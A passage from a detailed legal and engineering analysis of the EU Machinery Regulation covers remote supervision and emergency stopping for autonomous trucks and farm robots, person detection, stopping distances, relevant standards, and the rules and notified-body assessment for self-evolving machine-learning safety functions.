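The table suggests that the contradiction over permanence arose because the legislators added the definition describing the surveillance as non-permanent after the rule against operating with an inactive function had been written, and left the rule unchanged.

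The 2021 draft treated a remote supervisor as a driver, which arguably entitled the supervisor to the driver's main and emergency stopping devices under section 3.3.3. Those devices do not depend on a camera or on working protective devices. The entitlement was hard to reconcile with the conditions in section 3.2.4, but it provided a basis for an unconditional stop. The adopted text separates the supervisor from the driver and no longer clearly provides that basis.

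During the negotiations, the criticism concerned other parts of the section. CECE (2021), the European association of construction equipment makers, wanted the function to allow "at least" stopping and starting, instead of "only" those actions, so that it could also be used for remote control. It also proposed replacing the supervisor's "complete and accurate view" with a requirement that someone be able to monitor the working area. Its redraft kept the condition that the protective devices be operational, so a failed protective device would still have blocked the stop.

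By 25 February 2022, the French presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, had produced a compromise text that included "where relevant", the word "supervisor" and the order to move to a safe position and state. The Council collected comments on the text from eight countries. Only Italy commented on section 3.2.4. Like CECE, it wanted to delete "only", so that stopping and starting would be a minimum and manufacturers could add remote driving. It also wanted to delete "complete and accurate", which it expected countries to interpret differently. Italy did not mention the conditions for stopping.

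A further compromise text followed on 31 March. Nine countries, not including Italy, sent written comments on it, according to the Council of the EU's *List of working papers (WK) distributed in the Working Party* (2022). The Council's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil sur les machines* (2022), the draft negotiating mandate of June 2022, came after 26 working party meetings. Its summary of the main issues includes terminology, the list of high-risk machines and paper instructions, but not remote supervision. The member states' representatives endorsed the final compromise text on 25 January 2023, and the adopted Regulation contains both "only" and "complete and accurate".

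The most likely explanation is an oversight. The drafters were probably thinking of the danger of starting a machine without being able to see it, and wrote one condition for both starting and stopping. CECE and Italy both reviewed the section closely but do not seem to have noticed the result, and neither argued that a supervisor should be unable to stop a machine.

### Readings that keep a stop available

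One solution is to read the condition as covering only the orders that set the machine in motion. The Court of Justice, which has the final say on EU law, considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its words, and the purpose here is to protect people. The rule in section 1.2.1 against blocking a stop command also supports this reading. However, "those actions" plainly refers to the whole list. A literal reader could add that section 1.2.1 protects only a stop command already given, so it does not help a supervisor whose stop button is disabled.

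A manufacturer can avoid the problem and still follow the literal text if the truck stops by itself. Section 1.2.1 requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command, so a truck that registers a fault in its person detector must stop without waiting for the supervisor. The manufacturer can treat loss of the camera image the same way, as a case where the supervisory function is no longer active. The control system can disable the remote stop only if it has registered the fault, and the same signal can stop the truck. If the image freezes and the system does not detect this, the remote stop remains available.

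This works well as long as the automatic stop works. If the truck registers the fault but fails to brake, a second stop command sent through another channel might help, but the supervisor cannot send one. After a successful stop, the supervisor also cannot move the truck away from a fire exit until someone has repaired the camera or gone to the truck. This second restriction follows from the text on any reading, and it is easier to defend than the first because the supervisor would be moving the truck without seeing where it was going.

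The manufacturer could also provide a separate remote stop, such as a radio-operated button that halts every truck in the hall. Section 3.2.4 restricts what the supervisory function may do, and a button with no screen or alerts is hard to describe as surveillance. An authority might still object if the button sat on the supervisor's desk and gave the same order that the section restricts.

The automatic stop combined with a separate button is the safest of these designs, and it complies with the literal text on a reasonable reading of "supervisory function". A simpler design keeps the supervisor's own stop enabled at all times and blocks only starting and moving. This departs from the literal text, but an authority would have trouble showing that a working stop button makes the truck less safe, except in places where stopping is dangerous. The manufacturer should identify those places in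 the risk assessment anyway.

### Farm and construction machines

Remote supervision is harder in a field than in a warehouse because the working area is large, crops and slopes hide people, and mobile coverage may be poor. Fencing every field is rarely practical.

The German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, KAN, represents employers, employees, federal and state governments and accident insurers. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) describes driverless machines as potentially good for safety. At least half of all accidents on manually operated farm machines happen when people climb on or off, which they rarely need to do if the machine has no driver. But KAN points out that the public can generally enter the danger zones of these machines.

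KAN's demands concern the machine itself. It must detect people, including children, sufficiently reliably, and KAN considers the safety level of current driver assistance systems too low for this. KAN's only specific demand about stopping concerns a tractor with an attached implement: if the tractor's safety system finds the combination unsafe, it should prevent the tractor from moving off. KAN does not ask for a remote supervisor or set any conditions for one. This is understandable given its concern for bystanders, because a machine approaching a child lying in a crop must stop without waiting for a supervisor to check a screen. However, KAN does not address slower problems, such as a machine drifting out of its field, for which a supervisor would be most useful.

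CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, represents about 1,300 manufacturers. Its 2025 position on agricultural robots asks for harmonised standards, clear liability rules and lean procedures, and is wary of compulsory third-party validation. It notes that the technical standards manufacturers need for their risk assessments are still being developed. CEMA makes no specific demand on supervision or stopping, but its case for the technology depends on both. It promises work around the clock with less human labour, and much of that saving would disappear if someone had to watch every robot through the night. CEMA's members therefore have a strong interest in the reading that allows supervisors to pay only occasional attention.

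On construction machines, CECE took the position furthest from KAN's. It wanted remote control, and it also wanted to delete the rule that an autonomous machine must perform its safety functions by itself, because a supervisor might initiate or perform some of them. Deleting the rule would have suited machines with limited autonomy, which may need human help often, but it would also have made people's safety depend on the connection and the supervisor's attention. The legislators kept the rule.

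CECE may still have got much of what it wanted on remote control. Section 3.2.4 restricts a function "specific to the autonomous mode", but it does not appear to prevent a manufacturer from adding a separate remote control mode, in which the supervisor could become the driver of a stuck excavator and steer it out. The machine would then have to meet the rules for remote control, including the automatic stop when the signal is lost.

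### The Commission's guide

The Commission could use its guide to the Regulation to tell manufacturers which of these readings to follow. At the expert group's meeting in April 2025, CEMA asked whether the guide would clarify the law without going beyond it. The Commission confirmed this and said that the guide would include examples and best practices, while binding interpretation remained a matter for the Court of Justice. The Commission can therefore use the guide to endorse a sensible reading of section 3.2.4, but not to correct the text.

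Subgroups prepare the chapters, an editorial group reviews them, and the Commission's machinery expert group gives final approval. The editorial group's members come from the expert group, the market surveillance authorities, and organisations representing industry, trade unions, consumers, notified bodies and standards bodies (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025).

The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) shows that the French-led subgroup planned to take up autonomous machines only after finishing its work on overhead power lines. The experts' positions on AI safety functions varied so widely that the subgroup's leader drafted a base text for them to comment on. Later in April, the expert group gave cybersecurity and AI priority over mobile machinery, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the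 Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, and the Commission released them as a temporary and partial publication. They cover:

- protection against corruption (tampering with software, data or connections), and the safety of control systems
- seats and restraint systems
- vibrations
- contact with live overhead power lines.

IBF Solutions reported that, as of 11 November, the explanations of autonomous mobile machinery were still being finalised and the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission aimed to publish the complete guide before the end of the year. The missing chapters could appear sooner because the European Commission (2026) had agreed to publish each chapter once the expert group approves it.

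Even a finished chapter may leave out much of what manufacturers need. IBF Solutions reports a proposal at the April 2026 meeting to omit references to type-C standards, which cover particular kinds of machine, so that the guide would need less updating. But a year earlier, a representative of the European standards organisations had told the expert group that the new requirements for mobile machinery seemed to be going mostly into type-C standards. Details such as what a supervisor's screen must show, or how long a truck may run without a signal, are therefore more likely to appear in those standards than in the guide.

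The Commission intends to carry most existing machinery standards over to the Regulation. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) reports that the Commission is checking them for gaps on new requirements, including autonomous behaviour, and will cite incomplete standards with restrictions. A truck maker that follows such a standard will have no presumption of conformity on the points covered by the restrictions. If remote supervision is one of them, the maker will have to interpret section 3.2.4 itself and justify its interpretation in the technical file.

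## Machines that must protect people without human help

Emergency stops and remote supervision both depend on a person noticing the danger and reacting in time. The Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous machine to protect people without waiting for a command. The machine must either detect people in its way and avoid hitting them, or work where people cannot get in its way.

One argument for automatic protection is that a sensor on the truck, unlike a supervisor, can check the aisle many times a second, all night, without a radio link. Another is that it makes the manufacturer responsible, who can change the brakes, the speed and the sensors, while a worker who steps out from behind a rack can only try to jump back.

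Section 3.3 of Annex III directly supports this view. It requires the control system to perform the safety functions "by itself", whatever a supervisor orders, and this also limits what the manufacturer can write in the risk assessment. If the truck could set off while someone is kneeling in front of it, the manufacturer cannot rely on the supervisor to check the camera first.

In the European Union's consolidated text, the rule covers the safety functions "as set out in this section". "This section" could mean section 3.3 alone (mainly starting, travelling and steering) or the whole chapter on mobile machinery. The definition of autonomous mobile machinery supports the wider reading, because it refers to "all the essential safety functions". On either reading, section 3.3 requires the machine to perform these functions but does not specify how well it must perform them.

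### Enclosed zones and detection devices

Section 3.3.3 gives the manufacturer two ways to protect people from a moving autonomous machine. The risk assessment determines whether the machine needs one or both.

- **An enclosed zone.** The machine moves and works inside a boundary fitted with guards or protective devices. For the truck, this could be a fence with a gate that stops every truck inside when someone opens it, or a light curtain across the entrance.
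- **Detection devices.** The machine carries devices intended to detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle in its vicinity that could endanger people, animals or the machine's safe operation.

An enclosed zone doesn't need to detect people, but it protects only those outside it. A technician who goes in to recover a fallen pallet needs another safeguard, such as an isolator or detectors on the trucks. Detection devices let people and trucks share an aisle, but people's safety then depends on whether the devices detect them.

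The detection requirement covers "any human", with no minimum height and no exception for people lying down. However, the devices need only be "intended" to detect people, and the section sets no success rate. The section also has no specific rule for what the machine must do after detecting someone. Its general duty to slow, stop and brake safely applies, so a truck may steer around a person if this is safe.

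Under section 3.3.2, the machine's movement must also take into account the risks of the area where it is meant to travel and work. A truck that is safe in a wide, dry aisle may not be safe on a wet loading ramp or at a blind corner. The section on batteries extends collision protection to the truck's trips to its charging station. If the machine tows anything, the movements of the whole combination must not put people at risk. A truck pulling three trailers can safely pass a worker at a corner and then hit them with the last trailer, which cuts the corner more tightly.

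Under section 3.3.5, a failure of the power supply to the power steering on a machine with a driver must not prevent the driver from steering while the machine comes to a halt. The same section requires that a steering failure on an autonomous machine have no impact on safety. The truck could compare the actual angle of its wheels with the commanded angle and brake when they differ. If the wheels jam on a curve with a radius of 5 metres, a truck that needs 1.9 metres to stop would still drift about 0.4 metres to one side while braking, so it needs that much more clear space beside it.

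The manufacturer must also document the detector. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. An authority investigating an accident can therefore check whether the manufacturer knew that the detector often missed, for example, people who were kneeling.

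### Stopping distance and the detection field

A truck can stop for a person only if its sensors reach further than its stopping distance. That distance has two parts. During the response time *t*, in which the sensor, the controller and the brakes begin to act, the truck continues at its full speed *v* and covers *v* × *t*. The brakes then slow it at a steady rate *a*. This takes *v* ÷ *a* seconds at an average speed of *v* ÷ 2, so the truck covers another *v*² ÷ 2*a*. Together:

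stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*).

As an illustration, suppose the warehouse truck travels at 2 metres per second, responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It covers 0.6 metres before the brakes act and 1.33 metres while braking, or about 1.9 metres in all. Other speeds give:

| Speed | Before the brakes act | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.08 m | 0.23 m |
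| 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.33 m | 0.63 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.33 m | 1.93 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.90 m | 3.00 m | 3.90 m |

The truck brakes when an object enters its detection field. At 2 metres per second, this field must therefore extend at least 1.9 metres ahead of the truck. It must also be wide enough for the load and follow the truck's path around curves. The manufacturer must add a margin for measurement errors and worn brakes, and base the calculation on the worst permitted conditions. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the minimum distance grows to 3.3 metres.

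A response time of 0.3 seconds may be optimistic for a camera. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the certification network of Germany's accident insurers, allows 0.3 seconds for detection alone. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), a British procedure for farm robots, allows up to another 0.5 seconds between detection and control action, and requires a clearance of at least 0.3 metres. A truck that took the full 0.8 seconds would need 2.9 metres to stop and a field of 3.2 metres to keep that clearance.

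These figures are for a person standing still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption in machinery standards, covers another 2.6 metres before it stops, so the two must be about 4.5 metres apart when the truck detects them. Separation monitoring for industrial robots applies the same principle. The robot continually compares its distance from a person with the distance both could cover before it stops. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, includes this method in its 2025 edition and would matter for a robot arm mounted on the truck.

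In a narrow aisle, a wide field would include the racks, so the truck would never move. Manufacturers therefore often let the truck switch between fields according to its speed and steering angle.

No field helps if a corner blocks the sensor's view. If a worker appears from behind a rack 1 metre ahead, the truck in the example travels 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and hits them at about 1.7 metres per second, not much below its full speed. To stop within that metre, it could approach the corner at no more than about 1.3 metres per second.

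### What the standards add

The Regulation contains none of these numbers, so designers turn to standards. The main one for the warehouse truck is ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023). It sets requirements and tests for the "personnel detection means", the system that detects people in the truck's path. The path is the whole area that the truck sweeps with its load and any trailers. The standard distinguishes a bumper, which signals a stop when it touches something, from a virtual bumper, which senses objects without contact and can make the truck stop, slow down or change course.

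ISO 3691-4 also regulates the building, because the condition of the operating zone strongly affects the truck's safety. A confined zone is enclosed to keep everyone out, while a restricted zone keeps out only unauthorised people. A binding annex covers how to prepare these zones. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones, which anyone may enter without training, so the same truck would need further justification in a shop where customers walk the aisles. The standard also contains no safety requirements for the trailers themselves.

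Farm machines have a more general standard. ISO 18497 has four parts, and ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the second, deals with obstacle protection. It requires designers to prevent missed and late detections, misclassification and errors in location, but it leaves detailed requirements to future standards for particular machines. It also admits that "there is no sensing technology that works perfectly in all conditions". Its examples of what can go wrong include:

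- crops, dust, fog or snow hiding a person
- low sun or deep shadow
- bumps that tilt a laser beam into the ground or the sky
- a person at the same temperature as the surroundings, whom a thermal sensor misses
- a recognition model with inadequate training or validation.

Part 4 contains example test procedures for obstacle protection, including in rain and fog, according to *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* (2025), a paper from researchers in Osnabrück. The paper also explains why a system that passes a test may not perform as well in another field. Fixed test sites have only their own weather and vegetation, and a sensor on rails is not exposed to the vibration and dust of a working machine. An article in KAN's *Hochautomatisierte mobile Maschinen* (2025) calls the level of safety in ISO 18497 unsatisfactory.

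ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) covers the machines and their associated systems and infrastructure. This suits a mine because the mine operator often controls who enters and can build part of the protection into the site.

| Standard | Machines | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Second edition, June 2023 |
| ISO 18497, parts 1 to 4 | Automated farm machines and tractors | 2024, replacing a single standard from 2018 |
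| ISO 17757 | Autonomous earth-moving and mining machines | Second edition, 2019, confirmed in 2024 |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots | 2025 |

### People the detector misses

The main objection to relying on automatic protection is that a detector may not register people whom its designers did not plan for or who were absent from its training images. Performance levels do not measure this risk. At level d, a safety circuit fails dangerously at most about once in a million hours. But if the detector overlooks one person in 50 and the truck meets one person an hour, the detector will overlook somebody about every 50 hours, even if the circuit works perfectly. Many of these people will step aside in time, but the comparison suggests that a very reliable circuit does little to protect people if the detector is poor.

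Few test results for driverless machines have been published, and the most detailed recent figures come from cars. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

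The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials, but the rate ranged from 2% for the Subaru to 84% for the Honda and 88% for the Mazda. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy when it wore reflective strips, whatever the lighting, although the strips help human drivers recognise a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate segments instead of a human figure.

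Later American tests found a similar pattern. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news item on tests by the motoring organisation AAA, reports that cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing sometimes improved the result and sometimes prevented detection entirely.

The tests show that a detector can work for one outfit and fail completely for another, and that the outfit it misses may be one people wear for safety. That matters in a warehouse where everyone wears reflective vests. The Subaru's record also matters, because manufacturers have to follow the state of the art, which may be much better than a poor detector suggests. The results do not give a failure rate for warehouse trucks, because the cars were much faster, the tests took place in the dark, and a car's emergency braking only assists a driver. Kidd and Spivey also chose difficult conditions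 and put the strips on black clothing, not on the fluorescent vests that most workers wear.

According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, though its effect on dark roads is negligible. Even imperfect detection can be worth having in a car, where it adds to what the driver does, but an autonomous truck has no driver to compensate when detection fails.

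Tests for mobile machines are stricter in some respects. DGUV Test requires the system to detect a person in every trial, from at least 20 positions, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. Further trials hide about a third of the person's body. However, the machine stands still, there is no heavy rain, dust or fog, and the test person is between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall. The person kneels in some trials but stands in those with an obstruction, so the test does not cover a worker crouching behind a pallet. It also does not cover children or people lying down, whom KAN wants tests to include.

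A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that misses one person in 50 still has a 13% chance of missing no one in 100 independent trials. ARRNet accepts detection in 95% of trials but also requires that there be no collisions.

Another difficulty with using the German test for autonomous machines is that it checks whether the system gives a warning, which is useful only if somebody is there to respond. Germany's accident insurers developed related test principles for assistance systems, and an article in DGUV Forum explains that such systems offer the benefits of AI without a rigorous proof of safety. KAN points out that EU machinery law does not treat assistance systems as protective devices. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a camera that passed as a driver's aid is good enough to replace the driver.

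### Sensors, speed and fences

One reply to the objection is to use certified sensors that do not need to recognise people. A safety laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam and signals a stop if an object above a certain size enters the field. IEC 61496-3, the standard for such devices, specifies them by the smallest object they can detect. Clothing affects a scanner less than it affects a camera that looks for human shapes, and the scanner does not have to be trained on images of people. Detectors that use machine learning are subject to additional rules as safety components.

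*ADAPT* (2025), a paper on an autonomous forklift for construction sites, applies a similar idea to a three-dimensional laser sensor. The software groups the measured points into objects, tracks them without classifying them, and predicts whether the forklift will hit them, given its speed and braking. If it predicts a collision, the forklift stops and stays still until an operator tells it to continue. Waiting for the operator also protects a worker who bends down out of the sensor's view after the forklift has stopped.

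The drawback is unnecessary stops, because the truck brakes for an empty box just as it does for a person. Scanners also have blind spots. One that scans a single horizontal plane near the floor can miss someone leaning into the aisle from a rack. Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French research institute for occupational safety, writes in KAN's magazine that safety scanners cannot cover every conceivable situation. Combining different kinds of sensors can cover some of the gaps. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a thesis on orchard robots, considers using a laser sensor to find the reflective material on high-visibility clothing, the same kind of material that made two of the car systems fail.

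Slowing the machine down helps with any type of sensor. In the illustrative example, halving the truck's speed from 2 metres per second to 1 cuts the stopping distance by two thirds and the energy of a collision by three quarters. According to the kiwifruit thesis, a slower robot's control system also has more program cycles to process the sensor data, so it may detect a hazard it missed at first. But a slow truck can still crush someone against a wall. A truck that is slow everywhere also delivers fewer pallets, so the manufacturer can limit the speed only where people are likely to appear suddenly, such as at the ends of aisles.

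A machine does not need to recognise people whom a fence keeps out of its area. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's accident insurers, assumes that technical and organisational measures can prevent harm from driverless vehicles more fully in restricted company areas than on public roads. Few measures protect people better than a fence where they and trucks have separate routes, but a fence is of little use where the work requires both in the same aisle.

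Given these technical gaps, Blaise argues that until a technical solution makes autonomous machines completely safe, we must examine whether they can comply with the Regulation at all. If they can, he says, users must plan for the remaining risks before buying them, with clear work areas, signs and training. His first point seems too strict, because the Regulation allows for the state of the art. But that allowance does not cover a truck that relies on a camera to drive fast through a shared aisle when a scanner and a lower speed would protect people better. An emergency stop within reach is still a sensible backup.

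Farms have the fewest alternatives, because fields are hard to fence and a scanner that stops for any object may stop for tall grass. People also approach from directions a robot's sensors may not cover. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) concerns a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. In an earlier analysis of it, the riskiest scenario was a person approaching unnoticed from the side while the robot moved from one row to the next. A low speed during that move and sensors on the robot's sides would reduce the risk, but a person hidden by the plants could still come within reach of the light before the robot detected them.

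## Limits on machines that change their own control logic

A manufacturer's stopping distances and detector tests describe an autonomous warehouse truck as tested. If the truck keeps learning in use, the results may no longer hold a year later. Suppose its person detector adjusts itself after each unnecessary stop. After a few hundred stops for plastic sheets and empty boxes, the truck may brake less readily for low shapes, including a worker crouching behind a pallet, even though nobody has edited the program and no part has failed.

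The Machinery Regulation deals with machines that change their own control logic mainly by requiring the manufacturer to set limits, before sale, on what the machine may learn and do. The manufacturer must build the machine so that learning cannot take it past those limits. A person then needs to intervene only if a limit fails or the manufacturer chose it badly.

Fixed limits appeal to engineers because a limit is much easier to check than a prediction. Nobody can say exactly which routes the truck will take after a year of learning. But suppose the designer has calculated that it must approach blind corners at no more than 1.3 metres per second. If a separate safety controller enforces that speed and the route software cannot alter it, the calculation holds whatever the software learns. Fixed limits therefore reduce how much manufacturers have to foresee. The Commission's reasons for the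 new law, which Taylor Wessing (2022) reproduces in a marked-up version of the draft, included doubt that manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

Limits are less useful for the detector. A truck can fail to recognise a crouching worker while keeping to its permitted route, speed and task. No simple boundary separates good recognition from bad, so somebody has to test it. The Regulation therefore also requires an outside body to assess learned safety functions.

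### What the machine may learn and do

The duty to assess foreseeable changes in behaviour before sale refers to an "intended evolution". A narrow reading might therefore exclude a detector that grows too tolerant of low shapes, because the manufacturer intended it to learn but did not intend that result. The manufacturer's general duty to identify the hazards a machine may generate should still cover it. The assessment must also include interactions between machines that work together as a whole. For example, if each of ten trucks learns that the others usually give way, two may eventually meet at a crossing without either slowing down.

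Further rules are in sections 1.1.6 and 1.2.1 of Annex III. In the European Union's consolidated text, some apply to every machine and others only to machines designed for different degrees of autonomy whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving":

| Rule | Machines it applies to |
|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation | All |
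| A log of interventions and of safety software versions, for five years after each upload | All |
| No actions beyond the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving |
| A record of how software-based safety systems reach their decisions, kept for one year | Self-evolving |
| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine | Self-evolving |
| The machine communicates its planned actions to operators, where relevant | Self-evolving |

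The first rule expressly includes the machine's learning phase but does not prohibit learning. The truck may learn that one aisle is busy in the morning, but not to wait for stronger evidence of a person before it brakes. A manufacturer could comply by freezing the detector and letting only the route software learn. It could also collect images from the warehouse, retrain the detector at its own premises and test the new version before installing it. Letting the detector adjust itself on the truck is much harder to justify, because a change that improves recognition of one shape may worsen it for another.

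An employer that retrains the detector may take on the manufacturer's legal obligations if the manufacturer did not plan for the retraining and it creates a risk that calls for new protective devices and changes to the safety control system.

The rule on task and movement space depends on how the manufacturer defines them. A controller can easily enforce the limits of a movement space by comparing the truck's position with a map. Tasks are harder to define precisely. An engineer can check whether a truck keeps to "carry pallets of up to one tonne between these racks and this conveyor", but not whether it keeps to "move goods efficiently". The Regulation does not specify how narrow the definition must be.

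The recording rule does not specify what to store either. A detector that makes ten decisions a second for 4,000 hours a year makes 144 million decisions. Storing 100 bytes for each takes about 14 gigabytes, while storing a 100-kilobyte image for each takes about 14 terabytes. The smaller record shows that the detector reported a clear aisle, but probably not why. The Regulation requires the record only so that an authority can check compliance on a reasoned request, which gives an injured worker no right to see it. If the detector's performance declines slowly over two years, the data from before the decline will be gone.

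### Who may correct the machine

The duty to make correction possible "at all times" gives only weak support for a right of override, such as a right for a worker who sees the truck turning towards a flooded ramp to overrule its route. The wording does not specify who may make the correction, and the essential requirements impose duties on the manufacturer rather than giving rights to workers or supervisors. The duty also applies to correcting the machine rather than a single decision. The purpose of correction is to maintain the machine's "inherent safety", and the Regulation uses similar words for safe design, the first of the protective measures.

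The phrase "at all times" instead supports reading the rule as a power to overrule the machine's decisions, because that has to happen at once, while repairing a design can usually wait until the truck has stopped. But a general override would conflict with other rules. A remote supervisor may only stop the truck, start it or send it to a safe position and state, and operators may not change its settings where this could be dangerous.

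The duty is therefore more likely to concern repair: withdrawing a faulty update, switching off learning or restoring an earlier version. The manufacturer's engineers, or technicians it has authorised, would normally do this. "At all times" would then mean that the machine must never get into a condition that nobody can correct. A detector that overwrites its only working version would fail this test. A truck that only the manufacturer's server can correct would arguably fail it too, since the server may be down or the manufacturer bankrupt. A safer design keeps the last approved version on the truck, where a technician can restore it. The AI Act deals with human override much more directly.

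No official guidance settles the question. According to IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*, the Commission's chapter on control systems, released in November 2026, explains the rules on outside influences and the five-year log but not the rules for self-evolving machines.

### Telling people what the machine will do

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to tell operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. This makes the other safeguards more useful, because someone who knows that the truck is about to reverse can step aside or stop it before it moves dangerously. This information matters more when a machine learns, because past experience with it may no longer be a good guide to what it will do.

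The section's examples are all forms of human communication: words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement. CEN's *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), a record of questions and answers from a webinar, explains that the list is not exhaustive, so an arrow projected onto the floor could also suffice.

The duty to communicate plans covers only operators, meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A worker picking goods in the same aisle may not be an operator, but may have the most need to know which way the truck will turn. Explaining the reason for a planned action is also difficult. Route software that works from a map can report that an aisle is blocked, but a neural network that steers directly from camera images stores no such reason, and an explanation generated afterwards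 may be wrong.

### Which learned systems need a notified body

A notified body must assess learned safety functions under two entries in Part A of Annex I. Point 5 covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Point 6 covers machines with such a system built in, unless the system has been placed on the market separately. If the truck maker buys a detector sold as a safety component, point 5 applies and the detector's manufacturer must arrange the assessment. If the truck maker develops its own detector, point 6 applies and the truck maker must arrange it.

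Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, lists the three procedures available:

- **Type-examination.** The notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then makes sure that production matches it.
- **Full quality assurance.** The body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system.
- **Unit verification.** The body examines an individual machine.

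Type-examination suits a product that stays the same. The certificate is valid for up to five years, and the manufacturer needs further approval for changes that may affect compliance. For a detector that keeps learning, the notified body will therefore probably have to examine the limits on its learning as well as its performance when tested.

Under point 6, the body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This keeps the assessment manageable, but whether the truck stops in time also depends on its speed, its brakes and the floor. The truck maker still has to show that the detector works with the rest of the truck.

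Learned safety functions may not always require outside assessment. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. If those conditions no longer apply, the Commission can move learned safety functions to Part B, which can allow self-assessment.

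Three systems that might be on the truck show where the boundary lies:

| System | Ensures a safety function | Keeps learning after sale | Notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector that adjusts itself | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Route planner that learns which aisles are busy | No | Yes | Not required |
| Person detector trained once and then frozen | Yes | No | Disputed |

The route planner stays outside Part A only as long as the manufacturer does not rely on it for protection. If the planner learns to keep trucks away from the canteen door at noon, and the manufacturer uses this in the risk assessment to justify a higher speed, the planner is performing a safety function, because its failure would increase the risk.

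At the expert group's meeting in April 2025, the European Commission said that the Machinery Regulation covers AI only when it is a safety feature. That is right for Part A but hard to reconcile with Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which confines every self-evolving control system to its defined task and movement space, whether or not it performs a safety function. A planner that learned a shortcut through the staff entrance, outside its movement space, would break that rule even if the detector worked perfectly.

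### Is a frozen model self-evolving?

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into a decision. If the manufacturer freezes them before sale, the detector will give the same answer to the same image for as long as the truck is in use. Whether such a detector still has "self-evolving behaviour" determines whether a notified body is needed and whether the rules on recording, correction and planned actions apply. It also affects whether the detector counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

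CEMA, the farm machinery association, told the expert group that self-evolving behaviour covers only AI that continues to learn in service. It argued that the legislators would have written "AI" if they had meant AI in general. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If all machine learning were self-evolving, one of the two phrases in Annex I would be redundant. Mücke and Hubert (2025) concluded that an object detector trained once offline was not adaptive after deployment, but they applied the AI Act's definition of AI, not the Machinery Regulation's.

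Testing organisations read the phrase more broadly. Intertek (2025), a testing company, holds that the evolution happens during training and appears in operation, so the phrase covers pre-trained and frozen models. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* notes that the term has no official definition. Its working definition includes any software that uses machine learning and works from generalisations drawn from data, whether it is trained before or during use. The institute's certification body is a notified body, so it would examine more products under this reading, while manufacturers would pay for fewer examinations under CEMA's reading.

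The Commission has instead tested whether anyone can predict how the machine will react. CEN's webinar record describes the same test and adds that the word "partially" was meant to close a loophole, so any degree of self-evolving behaviour is enough. When CEMA objected that even the most basic deterministic AI would need outside assessment, the Commission replied that predictability was what mattered.

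Even a frozen detector can be hard to predict. Beckers (2025) explains in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* that AI systems are deterministic at their core, but that tiny changes in conditions can greatly affect their decisions. Testing every case is also impossible. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of them are meaningless noise, but those that could show a person are still far too many to test.

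Recital 55, part of the Regulation's introductory explanation, does not resolve the dispute. It limits outside assessment of safety software to self-evolving systems that use machine learning. It excludes software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector meets the first condition but does not clearly meet the second, because nobody programmed its rules for recognising people. Gorenflos López points out that many gradations are possible between the two extremes. In one such case, a manufacturer freezes its detector but installs a retrained version every month, so the truck's behaviour keeps evolving even though each version is fixed.

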